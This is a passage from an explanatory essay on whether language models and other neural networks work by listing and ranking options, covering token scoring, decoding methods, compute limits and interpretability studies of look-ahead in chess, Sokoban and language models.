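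Both experiments had to be small because the number of guesses needed grows so quickly with the number of images. Coin tosses label 16 images correctly about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 images about once in 4.3 billion. The odds differ for random networks, but Peleg and Hein confirm that the number of tries needed also grows exponentially. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) compares the chance of drawing a trained network to that of picking one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

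Because guessing takes so long, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated what it would find. Their program moved through possible networks by changing a few weights at a time, and estimated how many networks had each level of training and test accuracy. Each estimate still took up to 645 hours. The networks sorted images into ten classes, and each weight could only be +1 or −1. The table gives the percentage of new images that their basic network classified correctly.

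| Training images | Digits: random guessing | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random guessing | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Gradient descent was better every time, but its lead on the digits shrank from 30 points to under 14 as the number of training images grew. Pakman and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. They also point out that ordinary networks, whose weights can take any value, may behave differently.

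Theoretical results are also mixed. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that a random network that fits its training data will tend to generalize if a much smaller network could fit the same data. The large network can reproduce the small one's behaviour in a great many ways, so a random choice is likely to land on one of them. But *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a simplified type of network, choosing at random among networks that fit the training data works less well as the layers get wider, until it is no better than ignoring the data, though it works better with more layers.

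No one trains large networks by enumeration, and Madhow and Wang say their random learner "cannot be feasibly implemented". But the experiments show that, on small problems, gradient descent and trial and error can produce networks that perform similarly. This weakens the objection that gradient descent must produce a fundamentally different kind of network.

### From the training method to the trained network

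A LeNet found by guessing processes a new image with the same sequence of multiplications and additions as a LeNet trained by gradient descent. It does not use the thousands of networks that were rejected during training. Trial and error in training is therefore not evidence that the trained network itself works by trial and error.

In the essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram describes training a grid of simple rules to compute a mathematical function. He changed one rule at random, kept the change if the total error did not increase, and repeated this 50,000 times. The finished grid takes an input and passes it through the rules once. Wolfram could watch every step of the calculation but found no identifiable mechanism in it, let alone a list of options. Variation and selection over millions of years also helped shape human brains, but that doesn't show that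 people think by generating variants and discarding the worst.

A system trained by gradient descent may still list and rank options. AlphaZero, for example, used a network trained this way inside a program that listed and scored moves. A network could also learn to weigh options internally if that lowered its loss, though the update rule doesn't require it.

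## How a trained model produces its output

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Whether premises 1 and 2 hold for a whole answer depends on how the forward pass computes its scores for the next token and how the program uses them.

### From text to scores

The forward pass starts by replacing each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers fixed in training. Large models use thousands of numbers per token. The model also has to represent word order, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens.

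The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer first applies attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes how relevant every earlier token is, converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. For "he" in "Anna phoned her brother before he", for example, "brother" might have a weight of 0.7 and "Anna" 0.1, with the rest spread over the other words. The layer then performs further calculations on each token's vector separately.

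After the last layer, the vector at the end of the text summarizes everything so far. The model compares this context vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that each token's score is the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the text "The cat sat on the" has the context vector (1, 2).

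- "mat" has the vector (1, 1), so its score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.
- "sofa" has the vector (2, 0), so its score is 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2.
- "moon" has the vector (2, −1), so its score is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0.

These raw scores, called logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + ...)

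Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, and T is the temperature, a positive number chosen by whoever runs the model. If the vocabulary had only these three words, the probabilities would be:

| Token | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 3 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 0.547 |
| sofa | 2 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.331 |
| moon | 0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.122 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token and a high temperature spreads it across more tokens, but their ranking by probability stays the same.

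### Whether the scores make it a ranking system

There is a good case for calling this ranking. The model computes a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, including thousands that would make no sense, and the next token depends only on those scores and sometimes a random number. In every layer, attention also scores the earlier tokens by relevance.

However, the model completes the context vector before it scores any token, so the layers that work out what the text is about run without going through the vocabulary. A chess program uses the scores of some moves to decide which moves to examine next, but the scores of "mat" and "sofa" cannot affect the forward pass that produced them. Attention rates words already in the text rather than possible answers, and it blends them instead of picking one.

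A regression model, which predicts a quantity, helps to separate the two views. If a model estimates the price of a flat as 50,000 plus 2,000 for each square metre, it outputs 250,000 for a flat of 100 square metres. It computes this price without listing or ranking any others. A deep neural network can output a single price in the same way, just as Stockfish's network outputs a single value for a chess position. If an engineer replaces the network's last step with a softmax over a hundred price bands, it will score a hundred options for every flat, though all its earlier layers may compute the same things as before.

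Premise 1 is therefore false of some AI systems, and for others it may describe only the form of the output. A defender of the argument could reply that the regression model doesn't reach conclusions either. That may be right, but the regression model doesn't list and rank options, so the defender would need a different reason, both for it and for language models.

The defender's better reply is that a context vector may contain several candidates in compressed form. The vector (1, 2) gives high scores to both "mat" and "sofa", and the layers may have compared the two while computing it. The softmax doesn't show whether this happened, so researchers have to look inside the network, as they do when they test whether a model plans later words in advance.

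A list of tokens is also usually not a list of conclusions. The first token of a 300-word answer may be "The", which could begin an answer on either side of the question. Ranking tokens amounts to ranking answers only when each possible answer is a single token or starts with a different one.

### Why the model is not tallying sentences

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) says that people who ask a model who first walked on the Moon are really asking which words are likely to come next, "given the statistical distribution of words in the vast public corpus". Shanahan means a mathematical model of that distribution, which runs without going back to the corpus to count words.

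A tally would also fail on any sentence outside the corpus. A trained network can handle such sentences, Aboulalaâ explains, because similar contexts have similar vectors. Suppose nobody has ever written "The lynx dozed on the", but the layers give it the context vector (1.1, 1.9), close to the one for the cat. Then "mat", "sofa" and "moon" score 3, 2.2 and 0.3, which softmax turns into 66, 30 and 4 percent. The model is applying what it learned from sentences about cats to a sentence that wasn't in its training data.

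Models can reproduce familiar text word for word, such as the "little star" that follows "Twinkle twinkle" in one of Shanahan's examples. But *Language and Thought* argues that they cannot generally answer this way, because there is not enough training data in the world to contain every prompt and its response.

### Choosing a token

The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so it would write "mat" every time.

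Sampling uses a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, "mat" covers the range from 0 to 0.705, "sofa" the range from 0.705 to 0.964, and "moon" the rest. If the random number is 0.80, the program writes "sofa". Over many runs, it would write "sofa" or "moon" instead of the top-scoring token, "mat", about three times in ten.

Programs often remove unlikely tokens before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would keep "mat" and "sofa", drop "moon" and rescale the remaining probabilities to 73 and 27 percent. The number of tokens it keeps varies with the context and may range from one, when the continuation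 is obvious, to hundreds, when many continuations are plausible.

Premise 2 is false for single tokens under sampling, because the model often chooses a token other than the highest-scoring one. Under greedy decoding, the premise is true for single tokens but can still be false for the text as a whole.

### The best word and the best text

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose a model is writing a two-word text that starts with either A or B.

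| First word | Probability of first word | Probability of best second word | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Greedy decoding picks A first because A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. The resulting text has a probability of 0.24, while the text that starts with B has a probability of 0.36. Choosing the most probable option at each step therefore does not always produce the most probable text.

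Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at once. With a width of two, it keeps both A and B after the first word, extends each, and finds the text with probability 0.36. This is a true search, like a chess program's. But it drops every partial text outside the best few, so it doesn't guarantee the most likely output, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026) notes. The survey describes beam search as well suited to translation and summaries, where the length is fairly predictable, and less suited to dialogue and stories.

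No program could score every possible text, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens. A program can sometimes find the most probable text without scoring them all, because adding a token never raises a text's probability. Once it has found a complete text with a probability of 0.36, it can drop any partial text whose probability is already lower. This is similar to alpha-beta pruning in chess. The method is too slow for everyday use, but researchers have used it to find a model's most probable text.

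### When the most probable text is a bad one

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ran such a search on a model translating 2,169 sentences from English into German. For 51.8 percent of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which gives higher scores to translations that more closely match a human one.

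| Decoding method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% |

The usual search methods worked well partly because they failed to find the translation with the highest model score. A larger and better model still gave its highest score to an empty translation for about a quarter of the sentences.

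The more good ways there are to say something, the less probability a model gives each one. Suppose a sentence has 1,000 good translations and a model splits 99 percent of the probability equally among them, so each gets just under 0.1 percent. If the model gives 0.5 percent to an empty translation, that is the most probable single output, even though sampling would produce a good translation 99 times in 100.

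Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that a perfectly trained model's most probable output can be a bad one. They imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and training data in which one example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad texts. A perfect model of that data would give each bad text a higher probability than any of the good abstracts. They then searched for the most probable responses of LLaMA-7B, a language model released in 2023, to 1,000 prompts. For 70.7 percent of the prompts, the most probable response was empty. For two versions trained further on conversations or instructions, the figures were 16 and 7.7 percent. When the original model's most probable response was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

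Researchers have offered different explanations for a related problem with long texts. One, included in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), is that the most probable text is often unlike the texts a model typically produces. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. Another explanation is that the most probable text has so little probability that small errors in the model's estimates determine which text ranks first.

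Holtzman and colleagues found a different kind of failure in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. When they gave it the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, so a decoding method that favors high-probability text kept repeating it. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text, which they attributed to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together received too much probability. They proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy.

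### Decoding in current models

Repetition became less common as chat models improved, but returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several openly available models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same long phrase at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a small model trained on a larger model's output looped in 30 percent of its answers, while the larger model looped in 4 percent. The small model also looped more on harder problems.

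Part of the proposed explanation is that an easy step can become more probable than the correct one. Suppose the larger model takes the right next step 70 percent of the time and restates an earlier fact the other 30 percent. The small model has learned when to restate, but it can't tell the right step from four similar ones, so it divides the 70 percent equally among all five, giving each 14 percent. Restating the fact, at 30 percent, is now the most probable option, and greedy decoding may choose it repeatedly. A higher temperature breaks the loop, but the small model still can't identify the right step, so its answers remain longer than necessary.

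Developers therefore advise against greedy decoding for these models. They usually recommend temperatures from 0.6 to 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). At those temperatures, a reasoning model regularly writes tokens that did not have the highest score, so premise 2 is false of reasoning models when run as their developers recommend.

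High probability can still be a sign of a correct answer. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared eight decoding methods on openly available models with up to 8 billion weights. When answers to different questions in a test were compared, the more probable ones were usually correct more often, especially in mathematics. But changing a method's settings to get more probable answers lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. Among several answers to the same question, probability was a poor guide to which was right. Probability seems to indicate something about how well a model can handle a question, but much less about which of its answers to choose.

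Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, had more success by favouring texts that are probable as a whole. Their program writes a passage, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after it and tends to keep the more probable version. On a set of 500 competition problems, this raised one mathematics model's accuracy from 49.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the 78.5 percent it reached with reinforcement learning. Sampling at a low temperature alone reached 69 percent, so the rewriting accounts for less than a quarter of the gain. The rewriting also required nearly nine times as many tokens.

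Favouring probable texts differs from favouring probable tokens. In the example with A and B, suppose A has two other possible second words, with probabilities of 0.3 each, and B has one other, with a probability of 0.1. Karan and Du's method aims to choose each text in proportion to its probability raised to a power, and they found that the fourth power worked best. In this example, that would start the text with B 76 percent of the time, while sampling token by token at the equivalent temperature, 0.25, would start it with B 16 percent of the time. They found that higher powers did not help, and they acknowledge that the most probable text is not necessarily the best reasoning.

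Even a program that did follow the highest-scoring path could miss the answer to which the model gave the most probability, because several texts can lead to the same answer. Suppose a model can write three correct solutions to a problem, each with a probability of 0.2, and one wrong solution with a probability of 0.4. The wrong solution is the most probable text, but the correct answer has a total probability of 0.6. Raising every probability to the fourth power and rescaling would increase the wrong answer's probability to 0.84. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that when a program sampled several solutions and took a vote, favouring probable texts in this way reduced accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

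### How much one forward pass can compute

A forward pass has a fixed number of steps for a given length of text. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, measured this on a small Llama model. Any prompt of 17 tokens took 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations, whether it was a request to explain renewable energy or an algebra problem. A single forward pass therefore cannot spend longer on a harder problem, as a chess program can on a difficult position.

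They argue from this that language models must fail at complex tasks. The computation in a forward pass grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, so a task whose computation grows faster than that will need more steps than the model performs once the prompt is long enough. They conclude that a model given such a task "will unavoidably hallucinate", and that a second model cannot reliably check the first one's work.

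The principle is sound for a single forward pass, but the examples given for it don't support such a broad conclusion. One is multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers), which takes about n³ steps by the ordinary method. The prompt has to contain both matrices. Two 100 × 100 matrices hold 20,000 numbers, so N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million, while the multiplication takes about a million steps. The forward pass therefore has enough operations, though its weights may not perform the right ones.

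Another example is listing every string of a given length. If each token can take one of two values, there are 1,024 strings of ten tokens, and writing them all out takes 10,240 tokens. The model runs a new forward pass for each token it writes, so the computation grows with the length of the list.

The reply from chain of thought uses the same fact. At the rate Sikka and Sikka measured, about 6.4 billion operations per token, a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens adds at least 6.4 trillion operations. Each intermediate result also becomes input to later forward passes, so a model can add two long numbers digit by digit instead of all at once. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this is enough, because a single step may be too complex and because models cannot write enough tokens for many tasks. The second objection is right about some tasks. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack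 of disks between pegs, takes more than a million moves with 20 disks, which few models could write out in full.

Other tasks on their list are hard for any machine. One is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every other route. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years. A model with tools can write a program that uses better methods, or one that prints the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. Vishal Sikka accepts this reply. He told Wired, as quoted by Futurism, that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations".

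The limit also counts against premise 1. A forward pass with 109 billion operations cannot examine 6 × 10¹⁶ routes one by one. If a model proposes a good route in a single pass, it must have found that route without ranking all the others. It may have used a rule of thumb, such as going to the nearest city next, which may not give the shortest route.

### Models that do not write from left to right

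Diffusion language models can produce the last word of a sentence before the first. As Aboulalaâ explains, diffusion models turn noise into data by reversing a process that gradually destroys data. In a common version for text, the program starts with a row of blanks. The network computes probabilities for all the blanks at once, the program fills in some of them, and the network runs again with those words in place. Some versions can also replace words they have already written.

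These models still score every token in the vocabulary, but for many positions at once. Tokens that score well in their own positions may not fit together. Suppose a two-word blank could equally well be "New York" or "Los Angeles". The network gives 50 percent each to "New" and "Los" in the first position, and to "York" and "Angeles" in the second. If the program samples both words at once, half of its outputs will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling in one word and running the network again lets the second word depend on the first.

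## Planning ahead inside a trained network

A trained network that plans ahead may weigh options inside a single forward pass, or it may follow just one line of consequences, from a move to the likely reply and then to the next move. Researchers have looked for both kinds of planning in game-playing networks and in language models.

### Reading and changing internal activity

A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes during a forward pass. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from those activations. For example, researchers could record a chess network's activations in thousands of positions, train a probe to predict the player's move after next, and test the probe on new positions.

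If the probe is accurate, the activations contain enough information to work out that later move. But the probe may be partly calculating the move itself from the current position, which the activations also contain. Researchers can check this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which passes on information about the position but has learned nothing about chess. Even if the probe is much more accurate on the trained network, that does not show that the network uses the information when it chooses a move.

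Researchers can test whether a network's choice depends on particular activations by changing them. In ablation, they set some activations to zero and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two slightly different inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. Suppose that removing a pawn from a chess position turns a winning move into a blunder. Researchers can copy the activations for a single square from the run without the pawn into the run with it. If the network then no longer picks the winning move, those activations carried information that the choice depended on.

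If an intervention has a large effect, the network uses some information at that point, but the effect doesn't show what the information means or what procedure uses it. Finding no effect proves little, since other parts of the network may carry the same information. Probes and interventions used together give the best evidence.

### Chess without a search tree

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer could play chess without searching a tree. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion training examples and would have taken one machine about 24 years. Their largest network had 270 million weights.

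The network receives a position and one possible move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 bands of winning chance. Its last step therefore scores a list of options, but using bands makes little difference to how well it plays. A small version solved 82 percent of test puzzles with the bands and 80.8 percent when it output a single number instead.

An outer program chooses a move by running the network once for every legal move and playing the one with the best expected result. Premises 1 and 2 are true of this combined system. But it lists only the player's own next moves, typically about 30, and none of the opponent's replies.

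The largest version reached a grandmaster-level blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6 percent for AlphaZero with a tree search and 99.8 percent for the Stockfish setting that supplied its training data. It could not have memorized most of the solutions, because only 1.3 percent of the starting positions were in its training data.

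The network had a weakness in positions it was clearly winning. Checkmate in three moves and checkmate in five both fell into the top band, and the network had no record of its earlier moves, so it could start one winning line and then switch to another. To help it finish games, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish, a chess engine that searches ahead, choose among the top five moves when all five scored above 99 percent.

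These results show that a network can learn much of what a search would find. They don't establish whether the network looks ahead, because it could choose the same moves by evaluating very accurately which positions are winning.

### Look-ahead in Leela's chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They switched off the engine's tree search and studied a single forward pass, which is enough for a Lichess rating above 2600. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for one square at a time.

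The researchers chose 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version of it did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though no piece moves to h4 until two moves later.

Patching confirmed this across the puzzles. Replacing the activations for the third move's destination square in a middle layer lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would cut a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Doing the same to the most influential unrelated square had a smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50 percent to about 37 percent.

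Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, that often passed information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one connection to zero had an effect large enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less. The effect was much larger than that of zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random weights.

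The 92 percent applies only to difficult puzzles that have one best line and that the network solved, so it is weak evidence about ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They found something like a direct chain of steps, in which the rook's checkmate is a reason for the knight's sacrifice.

People may also plan this way. In the online post *Reasoning is not search*, a chess player goes through a winning combination and says it involved very little tree search. The player mostly worked out what the next move had to prevent and then found a move that did so. But the player also listed some options, at one point narrowing the possible rook moves to three and rejecting one because of White's reply. A commenter objects that alpha-beta search also examines few branches when it tries good moves first.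 The player replies that people cut down the options by using features of the particular problem, which may be entirely new, and that search programs do nothing comparable.

### Two lines of play at once

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined whether Leela's network compares lines. Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of roughly half. Patching the destination square of one first move made the network more likely to choose the other. Patching the third move of one line often had the same effect, so the later moves of both lines seem to affect the choice.

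This is the best evidence that Leela's network compares options, but there is a simpler explanation. The probabilities of all moves have to add up to 1, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises the total for the others. The network could therefore work through each line separately and compare the two only in its final scores. Cruz's other results fit this explanation, since the attention head that Jenner and colleagues found appeared to carry information along each line independently. Even if the network does compare the lines earlier, it would be comparing only two lines, far fewer than the number of legal moves.

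Cruz also found some evidence of longer look-ahead. In puzzles with a seven-move solution, counting both players' moves, probes could identify the seventh move better than chance, though not reliably. They could also identify the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect. The network may use the replies indirectly, or it may represent them without using them. Cruz acknowledges that these methods cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

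### Right moves that the network drops

In some positions, Leela's network seems to find the right move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this by sending each layer's activations straight to the output stage, which produces move probabilities. This gives a ranking of moves for every layer, but the output stage creates the ranking.

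They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these ended in checkmate. A correct move could rank first in a middle layer by luck, so they repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues. The later moves of the winning line were present in the activations and still affected the probability of the correct first move. Probes read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy in these puzzles, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved.

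Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers favoured safer moves than its earlier ones. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations so that the network gave less importance to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before, so caution had helped in those cases.

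The network can also estimate who is winning in a given position. In 97 percent of the 8,648 puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. An outer program that compared those two ratings would have picked the correct move, and so would the network if it had been ranking moves by their consequences.

### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in planning procedure.

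Researchers used probes to find plans in the network's activations and followed how the plans developed. When they changed the plans, the network's behaviour also changed, so the network was using them. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation. The learned procedure strongly resembled parallel bidirectional search, which builds routes forward from the start and backward from the goal until they meet.

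*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) traces the mechanism in more detail in a Sokoban network. Some of the network's activations represent possible paths, and their strength works like a score that helps determine which branch the network keeps and when it backs up. None of these experiments comes closer to finding premise 1 inside a network. However, the Sokoban network runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can extend and revise a path over many rounds, whereas a language model's forward pass goes through each layer once.

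### A rhyme and a capital city

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports two well-known cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers looked in the model for features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how one feature led to another.

In the first case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of that line, before the model began the second. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led naturally to that word.

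This case resembles weighing options, since two candidates were active at once and the second was still available when the first was gone. It also shows that a choice about the end of a line can shape the words before it, even though the model produces one token at a time. But two rhyming candidates make a very short list, and the experiment did not show the model searching through other words to find them.

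In the second case, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which helped activate features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles a chain of steps in which the first result is an input to the next and no other candidate cities need to be involved. The model also combined this two-step route with a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

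Both cases are persuasive because the researchers changed an intermediate step and got the output the explanation predicted. But they may not be typical, because Anthropic's researchers said their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Plans that form during writing

There is a theoretical argument that every language model has to take whole answers into account. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, start from the fact that the probability of the next token depends on all the responses that could follow:

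P(token) = sum over all responses of P(token given the response) × P(response)

They say that this encourages a model to consider the full set of responses before it chooses a token. But the formula describes the correct probability, not the steps needed to compute it. Nobody has to go through all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 fair coin tosses to know that the first toss has a 50 percent chance of landing heads.

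The planning that researchers have measured usually covers only a short stretch of text. Yan and colleagues think this is partly because a prompt written by a person differs from the text a model would write itself, so the model is less certain what kind of response to give. As the model adds its own text, it becomes more certain and its plan becomes more stable.

They tested this by asking two small models for random guesses of people's heights, 60 in each of 69 sequences, and measuring how well the activations at one point predicted later guesses. The activations predicted the next few guesses much better than distant ones. Predictions at a fixed distance of a few guesses ahead improved as the sequence grew, until the activations accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's.

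This is weak evidence of planning. Each set of activations had thousands of numbers, but there were only 69 sequences to fit. The models also used greedy decoding, so they may have fallen into regular patterns that became easier to predict. Yan and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations would change the guesses.

The second experiment tested the first steps more directly. The models were given 64 numbers drawn around a hidden average and had to continue the series. When the hidden average was 10, Llama-3.1-8B's first number averaged about −2 across 100 runs. When it continued a series it had generated itself, its first number averaged 9.4. Llama's first number was closer to the hidden average when it continued its own series in five of the seven conditions, and further away in the other two. For the other model, Qwen-2.5-7B, none of the differences was statistically significant.

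### Two planning abilities

If language models mainly listed options, they should be good at answering questions about which options exist. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of ability in 11 models from three openly available families, Qwen, Gemma and Granite. The largest model had 27 billion weights. The test had 1,040 planning questions, 130 for each of eight tasks.

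Some questions were about individual actions, such as which actions are possible now, what an action would change, or where a proposed plan first goes wrong. Others were about everything that could happen from the starting point. A reachability question asks whether something can ever become true. A landmark question asks for a fact that every successful plan must make true at some point. If a parcel is in a locked room, for example, having the key might be a landmark for delivering it.

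Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether the models' uneven results reflected one planning ability or several. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. With one ability θ and one difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

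so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. With two abilities, one version of the method adds them together, which lets strength in one make up for weakness in the other. Another version works out a separate chance for each ability and multiplies them. If a model has a 90 percent chance on the first and 10 percent on the second, the multiplied chance is only 9 percent. In the additive version, a strength and a weakness of the same size would cancel out and leave a 50 percent chance.

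The multiplied version with two abilities best balanced accuracy and simplicity. It predicted 86.1 percent of held-out answers correctly, a small improvement over 84.7 percent with one ability. Versions with three or four abilities predicted slightly better still, so the choice of two depends partly on preferring a simple model.

Huang and colleagues distinguish "operational reasoning", which is reasoning about individual actions and their immediate effects, from "structural enumeration", which is reasoning about what is reachable and what every plan must pass through. An increase in model size that raised operational reasoning by 4.34 units raised structural enumeration by only 0.07. Using a chain of thought raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39.

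They also had models run a search close to the one premise 1 describes. An outer program let each model keep files of situations still to examine, situations already checked, dead ends and candidate answers. Of the eight models that could use this setup properly, seven were no more accurate overall with it than with an ordinary chain of thought.

On multiple-choice questions about whether an action could ever become possible, models got 69 percent right, where guessing would give 25 percent. They got less than 3 percent right when they had to write the answer themselves. This counts against premise 1, because the models could often pick the right answer but rarely produce it.

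A further experiment compared three conditions to look for the source of the difficulty. Qwen3.5-27B answered with a chain of thought, wrote a program to list the possible situations, or received a complete and correct list in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Chain of thought | Model's own listing program | Complete list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts can become true? | 56.9 | 35.4 | 70.0 |
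| What must every plan pass through? | 53.8 | 22.3 | 52.3 |
| Which actions can become possible? | 6.9 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| Which actions are possible now? | 39.2 | 27.7 | 43.8 |
| What would an action change? | 76.2 | 13.1 | 74.6 |
| Where does a plan first fail? | 93.1 | 55.4 | 94.6 |

The first row supports the name "structural enumeration", because the model improved when it no longer had to produce the list. A misleading list of the same length made the model perform much worse, so the content of the list mattered. But a correct list did not help with landmarks and hardly helped with actions that might become possible. The model's own programs mostly failed because they described the problem wrongly, and when a program produced a correct list, the model always gave the right answer. This suggests that the model often had trouble setting up the problem, before listing anything.

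The label is also the researchers' own choice. They avoided "search complexity" because specialists regard all planning as a kind of search. Listing every action that is possible now was difficult mainly on the operational side, even though it sounds like enumeration. Questions with longer plans were, if anything, easier on the structural side. The second ability may therefore be a mixture of skills rather than a general ability to list possibilities.

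As with Leela's network, the models sometimes answered wrongly even when they had the relevant information. Huang and colleagues trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66 percent of the time on average, while the models' own verdicts were right 50 percent of the time. The gap was largest for questions about what an action would change. On two of the three structural tasks, the probes were right only about 58 percent of the time, so the models seem to have had less of the relevant information there.

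### Whether language models can plan reliably

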